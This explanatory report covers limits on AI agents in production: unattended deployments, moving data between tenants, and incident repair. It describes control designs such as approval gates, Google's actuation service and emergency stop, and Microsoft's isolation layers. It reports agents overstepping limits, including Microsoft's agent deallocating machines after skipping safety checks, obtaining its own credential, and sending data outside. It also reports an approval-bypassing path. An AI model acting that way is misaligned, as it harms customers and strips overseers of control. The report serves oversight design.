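# Which actions AI agents may take alone in production: deployments, movement of data between tenants, and incident repair

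## The three actions and the systems they touch

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line or a cloud provider's interface. Companies that run online services use agents to read logs, write code and look for the causes of outages. Many of them do not let agents take three actions in production, meaning the live systems and data that customers depend on. The three are deploying a change that no person has approved, moving data from one customer's space into another's, and repairing an outage with write access, which is permission to change or delete things.

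All three actions involve systems and procedures that are older than the agents. Deployments use the pipeline that carries code to customers, moving data between tenants crosses the barriers between customers who share a system, and incident repair is part of the routine for handling outages.

### From repository to production

A code change begins in a repository, which stores a team's code and its history. An engineer prepares the change on a separate copy, then opens a pull request to ask colleagues to review it and merge it into the main version. Clare Liguori, an engineer at Amazon, described in 2020 what happens next at her company. AWS (2021), Amazon's cloud division, reprinted her account in comments to the US standards agency NIST.

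A member of the service's team must approve every change before it merges, and the pipeline blocks unreviewed changes. The reviewer checks whether the code is correct and has enough tests, whether existing alarms would detect a fault, and whether the team could return to the previous version. No engineer has to approve anything after that. Automation compiles the code, tests it in isolation, and installs it in a series of staging environments, which are copies of the service that customers do not use. The last of these resembles production as closely as the team can manage, including its alarms.

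Staging still misses some defects that appear only under real traffic. Google's *Canarying Releases* explains that test environments are never identical to production and that tests rarely cover every case. The usual answer is a canary release, in which a small share of machines or users gets the new version first. In Google's example, if a bad version fails 20% of requests and goes everywhere at once, 20% of all requests fail. If it receives only 5% of traffic, the overall failure rate is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%.

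At Amazon, the first machine with new code typically takes at most 10% of the requests in its region or zone. The system then replaces no more than about a third of a region's machines at a time and moves through regions in waves, starting with a low-traffic region. It monitors alarms for at least one hour after each single-machine stage and at least 12 hours after the first region before continuing. A typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region. If errors or delays cross a threshold, the system automatically restores the previous version, often before the on-call engineer has joined. AWS still avoids deploying at night, on weekends and on holidays, because an automatic rollback sometimes leaves manual work and people respond more slowly at those times.

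Nobody watches most of these deployments at Amazon, but a colleague has read the change beforehand. They are therefore not unattended as this report uses the word, which means that an action takes effect before any person has seen and approved it. If an agent wrote, approved and merged its own code, the same pipeline would deploy a change that no person had seen. The canary stage and the rollback would work as before, but no reviewer would have judged whether they were adequate for that change.

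Some teams require human approval later in the sequence, directly before production. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes such an approval gate, which stops an action until someone with authority allows it. A team can list up to six people or groups as reviewers, and only one needs to approve. Until someone does, the deployment job cannot read the passwords and keys stored for the production environment. However, administrators can bypass the gate unless the team turns that off, and the rule that stops people from approving their own deployments is optional.

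Amazon sends configuration, infrastructure changes and operating-system patches through the same kind of pipeline as code. This makes sense because, in Google's experience, pushes of new programs or new configuration trigger a majority of incidents. An agent that changes only a configuration setting in a live service has still made a deployment.

### From alarm to repair

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the discipline of keeping large services running. When a service fails, the response starts with an alarm, moves through diagnosis and repair, and ends with a written review. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe how Google divides this work into monitoring, investigating, approving a remedy and "actuating" it (carrying it out). They define an agent's autonomy level by which of these steps still need a person.

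Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, a guide to its Azure SRE Agent, follows an example incident in enough detail to show when the agent goes from reading system data to changing the system.

| Step | What happens | Reads or writes |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | At 3:47 a.m. a paging service reports high memory use on a production application | Reads |
| Acknowledgement | The agent marks the alert as taken | Writes, to the paging service only |
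| Diagnosis | The agent finds memory at 94% after a two-hour climb, no recent deployment, and a past case that a restart resolved | Reads |
| Proposal | The agent posts its evidence and recommends a restart | Writes a message |
| Approval | An engineer presses "Approve" or "Deny" | A person decides |
| Repair | The agent restarts the application | Writes to production |
| Check | The agent finds memory at 42% and reports the incident resolved | Reads |

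Agents also write to systems during the review after an incident, though not to production. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that a command-line assistant used by Google's engineers files the follow-up tasks, assigns them to people and exports the finished review as a document.

So only one step in the sequence changes what customers depend on. Mistakes in earlier steps can still do harm, but only through that step, as when a wrong diagnosis leads to a wrong proposal and a tired engineer accepts it. Google divides its tools the same way. Its AI Alert system only reads data, spending about two minutes gathering context before an alert reaches a human. A separate agent, AI Operator, can carry out repairs but needs a person's approval first for critical operations.

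There is much less research evidence for claims about repair than for claims about diagnosis. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveyed work on agents that operate networks and cloud services and found 13 evaluated operational systems. Eight were read-only. The other five proposed changes or executed them within narrow limits, and none of the 13 evaluations covered a full chain of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback. The sample is small, and companies do not publish everything they run.

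Repair and deployment overlap because a common repair, the rollback, returns a system to an earlier working version by deploying old code. But a routine change can take five days to spread, which is too slow for a repair. For urgent fixes, AWS lets teams shorten the waiting periods. To compensate, the company's most senior engineers examine the change, and the team watches the deployment as it runs. An agent acting alone during an incident would lack both the slow rollout and this human oversight.

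### How a shared service keeps its customers apart

A tenant is a customer or organisation whose data must stay separate from that of others on a shared system. For example, two hospitals may use the same records service on the same machines, but neither should be able to learn anything about the other's patients.

AWS guidance lists three ways to separate tenants in a database: each tenant can have its own database instance, its own schema (a named compartment) within a shared instance, or only its own rows in shared tables. Some providers separate tenants further by giving each one its own cloud account. The more tenants share, the more their separation depends on rules that software applies as it handles each request.

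Row-level security keeps tenants' data separate in shared tables. In the database system PostgreSQL, an administrator attaches a policy to a table, for instance that a session may see only rows with its own tenant's number. If row security is on but the table has no policy, ordinary users see no rows, which is a safe default. However, the table's owner is typically exempt, so an agent that connects with the owner's account would normally see every tenant's rows.

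Scoped credentials limit what an agent can access. AWS's *Shared infrastructure, isolated tenants* describes an example in which several clinics share one agent service. When a doctor signs in, the resulting token identifies the doctor's clinic. The service uses it to obtain temporary credentials labeled with the clinic; those for the agent's memory last 15 minutes. When a tool requests patient records, the cloud's permission system compares the label with the record's key and rejects any request for another clinic's records, regardless of what the model wrote in it.

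The document search in the same example has weaker protection. Clinics on the same price tier share a search index, and the tool's own code adds a clinic filter to each query. A query without that filter would search the documents of every clinic in the tier. AWS's *The isolation mindset* warns against this dependence because a developer will eventually cross a tenant boundary by accident. It says a shared mechanism outside the developer's view should enforce the boundary, and it also notes that a successful login proves only who someone is. For agents, AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation* recommends sending the tenant's identity with each request to the server that provides the tools, which then obtains credentials for that tenant alone.

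Copying a record from one tenant's table to another's is the obvious way to breach the boundary. Agents add less visible ones, because they leave copies of what they read:

- The prompt, the text that the model receives at each step, may contain records from two tenants at once. Anything the model then writes can draw on both.
- Logs may hold names or figures from a tenant's data in a place where staff or tools serving another tenant can read them. In the clinic example every log entry carries the clinic's identifier, which shows whose request it was but does not by itself stop anyone from reading it.
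- An agent's memory, the notes it keeps between sessions, may bring one tenant's facts into another tenant's conversation. The clinic example therefore gives every combination of tier, clinic and user a separate memory area.

An operator can view data across tenants without causing a breach. In the clinic example, the operator counts requests per clinic, and the table of counts stays with the operator. If an agent used that table to tell one clinic how busy another is, it would be transferring data between tenants.

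### The three actions, with their permitted neighbours

An agent performs an **unattended deployment** when it puts a change to code, configuration or infrastructure into effect in production before a person has seen and approved it. Opening a pull request is permitted. Bilal and colleagues make the same distinction more generally by splitting write authority into proposing and executing, so that a system may draft a change without being able to apply it. How separate the two are depends on the pipeline. Where a merge starts the release automatically, as at Amazon, whoever approves the pull request in effect approves the deployment, so an agent with permission to approve pull requests also has permission to deploy.

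**Moving data between tenants** means making one tenant's information accessible to another tenant's users or to an agent working for them, including in an answer. An agent may use a tenant's own data to answer that tenant's questions. Combining two tenants' data in a reply to either of them is restricted, even if the agent has deleted the names, because a small clinic's figures can identify the clinic.

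**Incident repair with write access** is any change an agent makes to live systems to end or limit an outage, such as a restart, a rollback or a shift of traffic. Proposing a change is different, even though the diagnosis may be identical. Microsoft's *Run modes* shows the difference with sample messages. In one mode, the agent reports a slow application, proposes a restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime and waits. In the other, it reports that it has already restarted the application.

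### Forbidden, deferred, or allowed with approval

Companies that say their agents "can't" do one of these things may mean any of three policies.

*Forbidden* means that no approval inside the system can permit the action. For example, Microsoft's agent never executes delete commands, so Microsoft sends users to its web portal to make deletions themselves. *Allowed with approval* means the agent may act once a person agrees to that particular action, as with the restart at 3:47 a.m. If the agent lacks the necessary permission, an administrator can, with a single click, approve the command and let the agent run it with the administrator's own permissions.

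An action is *deferred* when an agent may not yet take it alone but could do so once a stated condition is met. Without that condition, a deferral is hard to tell from a ban. Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then let it act alone in the kinds of cases where they consistently approve. Papapanagiotou and colleagues set a stricter condition for agents at Google, which must show sustained, statistically significant success against past incidents that human experts have checked. Even then, an agent may act alone only in specific, bounded situations. Microsoft's test measures how often people agreed with the agent, which is easier to collect but weaker evidence that they were right to agree.

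Microsoft's *Tool access policies* describes three kinds of rule for an agent's tools: deny, ask and allow. The software has no setting for "deferred", so a deferred action sits under "deny" or "ask" until somebody changes the rule. An outsider looking at the configuration could not tell whether a limit was permanent or temporary.

### What can be undone

All three actions have effects outside the agent's workspace, so a mistake can't simply be thrown away like a faulty draft. The people harmed are often third parties, such as the company's customers or those customers' patients, who never agreed to the agent's involvement. There is also little time to step in. Papapanagiotou and colleagues note that an agent's speed can make a failure larger and spread it faster than a human operator would. A staged release leaves hours in which someone can stop it, but a direct command to a cloud provider's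 interface may leave no time at all.

The three actions differ in how easily they can be reversed. A team can often roll back a deployment, and Amazon's pipeline does so automatically. But the new code may have written data in a format that the old code cannot read, and Google's engineers warn that when dozens of changes follow each other quickly, a rollback may also remove security fixes that arrived in between. Repairs vary more. An agent's traffic shift can usually be undone, and a needless restart causes a minute of downtime, but a deletion may be permanent, which helps explain why Microsoft blocks it.

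If one tenant's data is disclosed to another, the company can delete the copies it controls and cancel the credentials, but it cannot undo the disclosure once the other customer has read the data. AWS's *SaaS Tenant Isolation Strategies* calls any crossing of the tenant boundary "a significant and potentially un-recoverable event" for the business that runs the service. Canary releases and rollback limit the damage from a bad deployment after it has begun, but almost all the protection against disclosure between tenants has to work before the data crosses.

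## The case for a person before every production change

The most cautious common policy lets an agent read whatever an investigation needs but makes it wait for a person before each change to production. Defenders of this rule usually accept that agents are useful. They point out that most of an investigation is reading, which the rule allows, and that hardly anyone has published a test of an agent that changes live systems alone. They also want a person to answer for any change that goes wrong.

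### Where Microsoft and Amazon draw the line

After a year of running the Azure SRE Agent in production, Microsoft's engineers describe their current rule as "Reads stay autonomous, writes wait for approval, deletes are blocked." Restarting a single instance therefore needs a person's approval, just as taking a critical machine out of service does. Customers can loosen the rule by choosing the mode in which the agent acts first and reports afterwards.

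In one of several failures that shaped the engineers' thinking, the agent deallocated virtual machines (shut them down and gave up the hardware) after completing only three of the five required safety checks. The logging service had failed, and the agent should have stopped and called a person. Instead, it matched the situation to a stored memory of a case in which deallocation had been safe, and went ahead. Nobody had attacked the system. The agent had permission to deallocate the machines, so tighter permissions would have prevented this only by taking the task away from it. A person whose approval was required could have seen that two checks were missing and refused.

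The incident also shows that requiring approval for every write protects a company only if its engineers have found every way a write can happen. The deallocation took a path that the approval policy did not cover, so no request reached a person. The engineers have since closed a similar gap, in which an action they had blocked in one tool was still available through another channel.

Two more of Microsoft's failures involved no change to production. In one, the agent had no tool for interpreting a screenshot, so it sent the image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. It was a test image, but it could have held a customer's data. In the other, the agent found a password or key in a customer's repository, repeated it in its report, and stored it in memory with a reminder not to use it. Requiring approval for writes would not have prevented either failure. An agent can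 disclose a tenant's data during a task that looks like reading. After the screenshot failure, Microsoft blocked outgoing connections by default, using a control the agent cannot change. It is also testing a filter that removes secrets before the model sees them.

Amazon's team for Kiro, an AI coding product, gives its agent even less power. The team runs the systems that pass each user's request to a language model. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, Somarouthu describes an alarm at 2:33 a.m. on a Sunday, when responses from one model were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, with the evidence and a recommended next step. It had narrowed the cause to a production bug or a capacity problem, and the on-call engineer decided which to pursue.

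In a typical month the agent completes about 250 investigations unsupervised, at a median of 13.6 minutes each. Reads make up 96.9% of its tool calls. That figure supports requiring a person's approval before every production change, since only about three calls in a hundred would need it. But the team gave the agent read-only access to its cloud accounts, so the share partly reflects that restriction. An agent allowed to make repairs would presumably write more often. The figure also counts all calls equally, even though a single write can take down a service.

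The team withholds several things:

- Each unattended session starts with read-only access, and a request for administrator privileges returns an error.
- Credentials last for one session and cover only the task that the agent declared at the start.
- Only people may resolve a ticket or change its severity.
- The agent may draft a fix or a new alarm threshold, but a person must review it before it takes effect.

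The engineers don't want the agent to ask about everything, though. They told it to stop asking permission to draft code reviews, because the review itself is the approval. A person therefore approves the work once, before a draft becomes a real change.

Somarouthu's account of the failures supports this arrangement better than the speed figures do. One outdated line in a reference document led the agent to put the same mistake into several tickets before a person noticed. On other occasions, interrupted sessions saved raw ticket comments as if they were lessons, and later sessions treated them as operating advice. The agent had read-only access. If it had had write access, the outdated line could have led it to make the same bad change several times. Somarouthu does not report what share of the diagnoses were right, and his company sells the tool he describes.

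Tight limits on agents' autonomy are common outside operations too. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) summarises research by Pan and colleagues, who surveyed 306 practitioners in 2025 and studied 20 deployments in detail. They found that 68% of production agents ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and that practitioners limited autonomy on purpose to keep their systems stable. The research covered 26 fields and predates the current models, and a limit of ten steps is not the same as approval before each write. Still, the findings suggest that Microsoft and Amazon are not unusually cautious.

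### How much testing agents with write access have had

Bilal, Crowcroft and their co-authors give the most careful scholarly version of the argument. They ask whether the safeguards around an agent grow as quickly as the authority operators give it. They searched 16 groups of sources, including the main computing databases, for work published from January 2020 to 28 August 2026, and also kept some older foundational work. They found 4,886 records, screened the titles and abstracts of the 2,914 left after removing duplicates, assessed 585 full texts, and kept 185 as evidence.

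Only 28 of the 185 tested a language model on an operations task. The others include 95 on techniques from networking and cloud operations, such as tools that check a network configuration for errors, and 53 from other fields. The review keeps these groups strictly separate. A network checker may be a good safeguard for an agent, but its success elsewhere does not show that any agent has used it safely. Without this separation, decades of research on rollback and verification could make agents with write access look well tested.

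Those 28 direct tests include the 13 operational systems described earlier. The table shows where their developers tested them.

| What the system could do | Systems | Production or a real operational case | Test environment | Early live prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and advise | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Propose changes or make them within limits | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Most of the evidence about read actions comes from real operations, while most of that about write actions comes from test environments. None of the 13 evaluations included an independent assessment of a rollback. Of the 28 direct tests, only one was mainly about security, and none was mainly about how people work with an agent over a long period.

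The review shows that researchers have published little about whether agents with write access succeed, not that these agents fail. Bilal and colleagues did not have two people screen each record independently, and they did not register their method in advance. Another team might therefore move a system from one row of the table to the other, but it would be less likely to find a test of the complete chain from proposal to rollback that the review had overlooked in those 13 papers.

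A second survey, *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), reached much the same result. It audited 22 systems by what each did in its evaluation, rather than what its builders hoped it would do later. Fourteen only gave advice that a person carried out, six investigated with read access, and two had write access. The two surveys searched many of the same databases up to August 2026, so they are not independent samples. But they sorted the literature by different schemes, and both found the least evidence about agents that can change things.

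Zhao and colleagues also say what better evidence would look like. They grade each evaluation by its setting:

- Grade E1 is a benchmark, which compares accuracy on prepared data.
- Grade E2 replays past production incidents, so the data are realistic but the evaluators have the benefit of hindsight.
- Grade E3 is a user study or a working deployment, which shows that people use the system but not that outages get shorter.
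- Grade E4 is a controlled comparison in production that measures both recovery and harm.

Neither of the two systems with write access reached E4. One was evaluated in a user study and the other in interactive test environments. Zhao and colleagues warn that readers may mistake success in a sandbox for proof that an agent can run production.

This is a reasonable basis for the cautious rule that a person approves an action until someone produces E4 evidence for it. But the rule also makes that evidence harder to get. If every write waits for a person, a company learns how good the agent's proposals are but not what happens when the agent acts alone. Defenders of the rule can answer that a company should at least have good figures on proposals before it lets the agent act alone, and few companies have published any.

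Some researchers go further and advise against aiming for full automation. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes a support system in which the agent asks a human operator for knowledge it lacks, and the operator decides what it should learn. The paper judges from the state of the industry that building for complete automation is "prone to failure", but its own study supports only the narrower claim that the cooperative system was useful in production.

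Microsoft's engineers expect better models to make fewer mistakes, but they argue that better models will not reduce the blast radius, the amount of damage that one wrong action can do.

### Whether the standards require a human approver

Many companies that run online services already work under rules, checked by auditors, about who may change what. These rules don't settle whether a person must approve every production change, though supporters of human approval often treat them as if they do.

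PCI DSS is the security standard for organisations that handle payment cards. WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.1* reproduces the clause on production changes from version 4.0.1. A company must record the reason for each change and its effect on security, test it, have a procedure for returning to a secure state if it fails, and obtain "documented change approval by authorized parties". The clause does not explicitly require an authorised party to be a person. Stanford UIT's *Change Control Policy*, which applies the standard at a university, calls for the same documented approval for each change in a sample. A company whose software approves changes could show a record of each approval, but it would still have to convince its assessor that the software counts as an authorised party.

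The standard also requires separation of duties, so that the person who prepares a change is not the only one who controls its release. Under WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.4*, a company separates roles between production and earlier environments so that it deploys only reviewed and approved changes. Teams too small to divide the roles may use extra procedures instead. An agent that wrote, approved and released its own change would defeat the purpose. It is less clear whether a second, independent agent could act as the reviewer, since the clause requires separate roles and accountability but doesn't specify who fills the roles.

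NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, has similar wording. Under control CM-3, as described in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, an organisation decides which types of change to control. It then reviews each proposed change of those types, approves or rejects it with explicit regard to security and privacy, and keeps a record. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management* applies this control, in its Class C and Class D baselines, to cloud services that seek US government customers. The control makes the organisation responsible for approval but does not specify that a person must give it.

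Control CM-5, which limits access for making changes, refers to people more explicitly. In NIST's discussion of the control, reproduced in STIGViewer's *Access Restrictions for Change*, organisations give access for initiating changes only to "qualified and authorized individuals". Read literally, this would bar an agent from even starting a change, but the discussion is only explanatory. The control statement itself requires only that the organisation define, approve and enforce access restrictions.

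The clearest requirement for human approval is dual authorization, an enhancement to CM-5 described in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*. It applies only to the components an organisation selects, and two qualified individuals must approve and implement any change to them. Both need the skill to judge whether the change correctly implements what was approved, and both are accountable for it. If a company applies this enhancement to its payment database, no agent can change that database alone, however good its record.

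SOC 2 is an audit scheme from the American accountants' institute that business customers often ask cloud suppliers to undergo. It is closer to CM-3, because its change management criterion, CC8.1, calls for a company to authorise, test and approve changes without specifying that the approver must be human.

So in most of these rules the firm requirement is an authorised approval that someone can check later. A company that has a person approve every change meets it easily. Another company might try to meet it with approval rules that its engineers wrote and signed off in advance, which the wording does not rule out. But that company could not show an auditor that a person had looked at the particular change, which supporters of the cautious rule see as the point of having an approver.

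### What governments recommend for agents

Guidance specific to agents refers to people much more directly. The fullest is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), the American cyber security and infrastructure agency, announced its release on 1 May.

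The agencies advise organisations to require human approval before an agent takes a high-impact action. Their examples of actions where an error could do serious harm are system resets, network egress (data leaving the network) and the deletion of critical records. Many incident repairs involve a reset, and moving a tenant's data can involve egress. The agencies do not list deployments among these examples, although a deployment to every customer would probably have a high impact. They also want designers or operators to decide which actions need approval, so that an agent cannot classify its own action as harmless.

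In one of the agencies' invented scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, which would have saved the logs without delaying the patch.

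The agencies are stricter than Microsoft in telling organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out many production incidents even with approval. They are more permissive elsewhere in the same document, where they recommend widening an agent's autonomy in phases. They also accept approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and add a person only when the stakes are high. Requiring a person's approval for *every* production change therefore goes beyond what the agencies of these five countries ask for, at least for actions with moderate stakes. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice on human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, and again described lower-risk uses as a starting point for wider autonomy.

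Singapore takes a similar position. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's regulator for digital industries, advises companies to require human approval in these cases:

- when the stakes are high, as in editing sensitive data;
- when nobody can reverse the action, as in permanently deleting data or making a payment;
- when the agent does something unusual, such as opening a database outside its assigned work.

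IMDA advises refusing an action by default if the approver cannot be reached or if no policy covers a new kind of action. It also concedes that having people continuously oversee all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale.

IMDA's case study of CodeBuddy, a coding agent that engineers at the Chinese company Tencent use, shows how much "human approval" can vary. CodeBuddy reads files without asking. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval to run a shell command can be permanent for a project or for that command. After a permanent approval, later commands can run without anyone reviewing each one. Tencent limits the risk by requiring fresh approval when a command that resembles an approved one looks suspicious. Still, a company could truthfully say a person had approved its agent's commands when nobody had seen the one that caused an outage. Microsoft's rule for writes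 is stricter because it requires separate approval for each change.

All of this guidance is voluntary. It also relies on the approver noticing a bad request, and evidence from other kinds of automation gives reason to doubt that they will.

### Delay during an outage

The main drawback of the rule is delay. Customers still cannot use the service while a request for approval sits unread. If a company also follows IMDA's advice to refuse by default, the agent makes no repair when no engineer can be reached, even if it has found the right fix.

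Microsoft's engineers write that if every meaningful action needs approval, the human is "still operating the system one click at a time". An agent may call its tools hundreds of times in one incident and change its plan between any two calls. Requiring approval for each step removes the benefit of using an agent, but if a person approves only the plan, nobody checks what the agent does afterward.

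Somarouthu answers that the agent has already removed the slowest part of the wait. Engineers on his team now review a finished investigation at 2:46 a.m. instead of starting one at 2:33, and he describes the on-call engineer's pager as turning into a "decision queue". The remaining wait depends on when the pager goes off. Suppose it goes off with the alarm and the engineer needs 20 minutes to get to a keyboard. The agent finishes after 13 minutes and 35 seconds, so its diagnosis waits about six and a half minutes before anyone reads it. If the team lets the engineer sleep until the diagnosis is ready, the diagnosis waits the full 20 minutes. Somarouthu gives no figure for the time between a finished diagnosis and a decision, so we can't tell how much delay approval adds.

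The answer is strongest when the cause is obscure. A week before the Sunday alarm, errors from a newly added model had looked like a general shortage of capacity. The agent matched each error to the record of where the request had gone and found that 96.5% of them came from just two of the isolated groups of servers that handle requests, which led to a hidden bug in another team's system. A person searching alone on a weekend night would have taken far longer than any approval takes. The answer is much less convincing when the cause is familiar and the remedy is a restart that has worked before, because most of the remaining delay is then the wait for a person.

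Companies can handle some familiar cases with fixed automation, as Amazon does when its pipeline rolls back a bad release without asking anyone. Engineers reviewed that rule before it went into service, so a person approved the response in advance, though not each use of it. Someone who wants a person to approve every production change can accept such automation and still require agents to get approval in situations that no fixed rule covers. This would shorten many outages, but it would mean accepting that approving a type of action in advance is sometimes enough.

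The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners answer the objection by saying that organisations should put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and tests mature. This is persuasive when a wrong repair could spread an outage or destroy data. But a longer outage does harm beyond lost efficiency, for example when a hospital cannot open its records.

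Microsoft's engineers require a person to approve every write, but they no longer regard this rule as their final design. They call it safe but object that it treats every change alike. They are building a separate guard, outside the agent's control, to score each proposed action by what it does, which system it affects, and whether the evidence for it is current and confirmed. Low-risk actions would go ahead without approval, but a person would still have to approve actions that affect critical systems or rest on weak evidence. The engineers describe this as the least settled part of their design. Under it, the agent could restart a disposable test machine on good evidence without approval, but the virtual machine with two unfinished safety checks would have to wait.

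## The case for granting bounded actions step by step

The guard Microsoft is building fits a different view of agents' limits, in which a company grants autonomy one action at a time. The company might first let an agent restart a test machine, later let it shift traffic away from a failing site, and never let it delete a database. Each grant covers a bounded action, one whose worst result the company has limited in advance, and the company can revoke the grant.

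Supporters of granting actions step by step mostly accept that agents make mistakes and that researchers have rarely tested them with write access. They object to treating every write alike, because an engineer who has to approve each harmless restart has less attention left for the request that could take down a database. Google's engineers also project that development will speed up fourfold as AI tools write more code, and they say Google can hold its operating costs steady only if agents repair some incidents themselves. The projection is their own, but any company whose code grows faster than its on-call staff would face the same pressure.

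Google and Microsoft have published the most complete designs for granting autonomy this way. Google's mainly covers how an agent gains authority, while Microsoft's focuses on keeping an agent from exceeding the authority it has.

### Google's five levels

Papapanagiotou and colleagues define levels from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where an agent manages an incident from start to finish.

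| Level | What the system does | What people still do | What it takes to reach the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Nothing | Investigate, approve and carry out every change | – |
| L1, assisted | Monitors, investigates and suggests a cause | Approve each change and make it by hand | Tools for monitoring and investigation, and teams that use them |
| L2, partial autonomy | Also makes the change | Approve each plan beforehand | Confidence that the system proposes correct actions, and a safe way to carry them out |
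| L3, high autonomy | Also approves its own actions in specific, well-defined cases | Handle new kinds of incident | High precision and reliability, with strong safety controls |
| L4, full autonomy | Plans several actions, watches their effects and changes course until the service is stable | Nothing during the incident | The ability to resolve complex incidents that take several steps |

This follows the paper's text, which doesn't exactly match its table. The table already assigns monitoring to automation at L0, and it has a column headed "Mitigate" where the text discusses approval. The second mismatch matters more because L3 differs from L2 by removing the person who approves the change, and someone who read only Google's table could miss that.

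An agent can act at L3 in one well-understood scenario and at L2 everywhere else. Google also uses L2 as a short stage while engineers come to trust the safety controls, and as the level an action drops to when a safety check fails.

Whether an agent moves from L2 to L3 depends on how well it handles past incidents in testing. Google sorts the test data by quality. Automatic rules produce the "bronze" labels, human experts verify the "gold" labels, and programs produce "silver" labels that Google calibrates against the gold. Errors in the labels can make an agent look better or worse than it is, so experts keep reviewing a varied sample of incidents to correct the estimate of its performance.

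Every night Google tests its agents on recent real incidents. A language model grades the agent's reasoning and tool use, and a fixed rule scores the repair it finally chooses. An agent that answers "roll back" gets no credit unless it also names the exact program and version.

That is a demanding test of whether the agent would have done what people did, but it is weaker evidence about what would have happened if the agent had acted. The scoring counts a different repair as wrong even if it would have worked, and a replay can't show the side effects of any repair. This is E2 evidence on the scale that Zhao and colleagues use.

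The gold labels can also contain errors. When an engineer marks an incident as mitigated, the system suggests what the repair was, and the engineer accepts, edits or rejects the suggestion. This saves tedious work, but a tired engineer may accept a wrong suggestion, adding an error to the data later used to decide whether an agent may act alone.

### A traffic drain from request to result

An example repair helps explain Google's design. Suppose a region has four cells, each a group of machines that serves a quarter of the traffic, and one cell starts returning errors. An operator can drain it by removing it from the load balancer, which spreads requests across the cells. The other three then take its share.

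AI Operator, Google's repair agent, is designed to respond to the alert first. It runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how experts handled similar incidents. If it can't find the cause or the case falls outside its limits, it hands the incident to an engineer with everything it has found. In this example it concludes that the cell is faulty and that a drain would help.

The agent can't perform the drain itself because Google puts a separate actuation service, which the paper also calls Actus, between the agent and the tools that change production. The service lists the repair tools the agent may use, such as draining traffic or adding capacity. The agent chooses one and submits a request. The service then fills in the exact parameters and turns the request into a plan, so the agent never runs a script of its own.

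A dry run then predicts the plan's effect without changing anything. Google requires every system that agents use to support dry runs. The service also checks that the drain responds to an open incident and doesn't conflict with another action under way.

The check for concurrent actions matters because two drains that are safe separately can be unsafe together. If all four cells run at 60% of capacity, draining one raises the other three to 80%. Draining a second at the same time would put the remaining two at 120%. At a daily peak, with every cell at 80%, even one drain would push the others to about 107%. Google's control layer therefore checks for spare capacity and limits how many changes can happen at once, whether an agent or a person makes the request.

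Suppose AI Operator asks to perform the drain at L3. If the service finds that the risk is high or production is in an unusual state, it lowers the request to L2 and asks an engineer for approval. A good record with drains lets the agent ask to act alone, but the service decides whether to allow it based on current conditions.

After the drain, the service queries the infrastructure to confirm that the change took effect. AI Operator separately waits for a set period to see whether the alert clears. Both checks are necessary because a drain can go as planned and leave the outage unchanged. If the alert persists, the agent investigates again and looks for another repair.

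Engineers also have an emergency stop, which Google calls the "Red Button". They can use it to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permission from all agents at once.

All of this limits the damage from a wrong diagnosis but doesn't correct the diagnosis. If the errors really came from a database that all four cells share, the service could still allow the drain, since an incident is open and the region has room. The drain would do little harm, but the outage would continue while the agent waited to see whether the drain had worked.

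### What runs at Google today

AI Operator currently works at L2 for critical operations, where an engineer must accept each repair, and at L3 for minor incidents, which it repairs alone. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that it has run in thousands of incidents, and they describe no agent at L4.

The paper doesn't define a minor incident, though that definition now determines whether a person sees a repair before it is made. An outage can look small in its first minutes and turn out to be large. Amazon's Kiro team lets only people change a ticket's severity. That rule would matter even more at a company where an agent may act alone on low-severity incidents.

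L3 and L4 are also less distinct in practice than in their definitions. AI Operator already tries another repair when the first one fails, which is part of Google's description of L4. The actuation service keeps this from becoming full autonomy if every new attempt goes through the same checks as the first.

### Microsoft's four layers

Microsoft's engineers assume that an agent will eventually do anything its environment permits, whether through an attack or an ordinary mistake. In an early test, their agent obtained a new credential for itself instead of using the system that was supposed to supply one. They concluded that they had to put the controls where the agent could not read or change them, and built four layers of enforcement.

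The program that directs the agent, applies the rules and obtains credentials runs in a trusted environment. Code that the model writes runs separately in a microVM, a small virtual machine. Microsoft chose microVMs over containers, a lighter form of isolation, because containers on one machine share a kernel, the core of the operating system. Each agent's microVM has its own kernel, so a fault there is less likely to give the agent access to the host. The agent can install software and start any process inside the microVM, but it can't reach the rules that govern it, because they are on a different system.

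**The agent can use credentials without holding them.** Its tools have to log in to code repositories and cloud services. When a tool needs a credential, it receives a placeholder that is useless by itself. A proxy at the edge of the microVM replaces the placeholder with a real, short-lived credential as the request leaves. Each placeholder works once, for one tool call, one destination and one approved operation. If the agent has permission to update one branch of one repository, it can't use the same placeholder to open another repository or change who has access.

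This protects the credentials the agent uses to log in, but not passwords that appear in plain text in a log or configuration file. Microsoft's filter for those passwords is still an internal pilot.

The third layer, an unfinished guard, would score the risk of each write by its operation, target and evidence, and let low-risk writes go ahead without approval. A list of permitted commands could not do this, because the same restart may be harmless or dangerous depending on what relies on the machine and whether the model invented part of the evidence.

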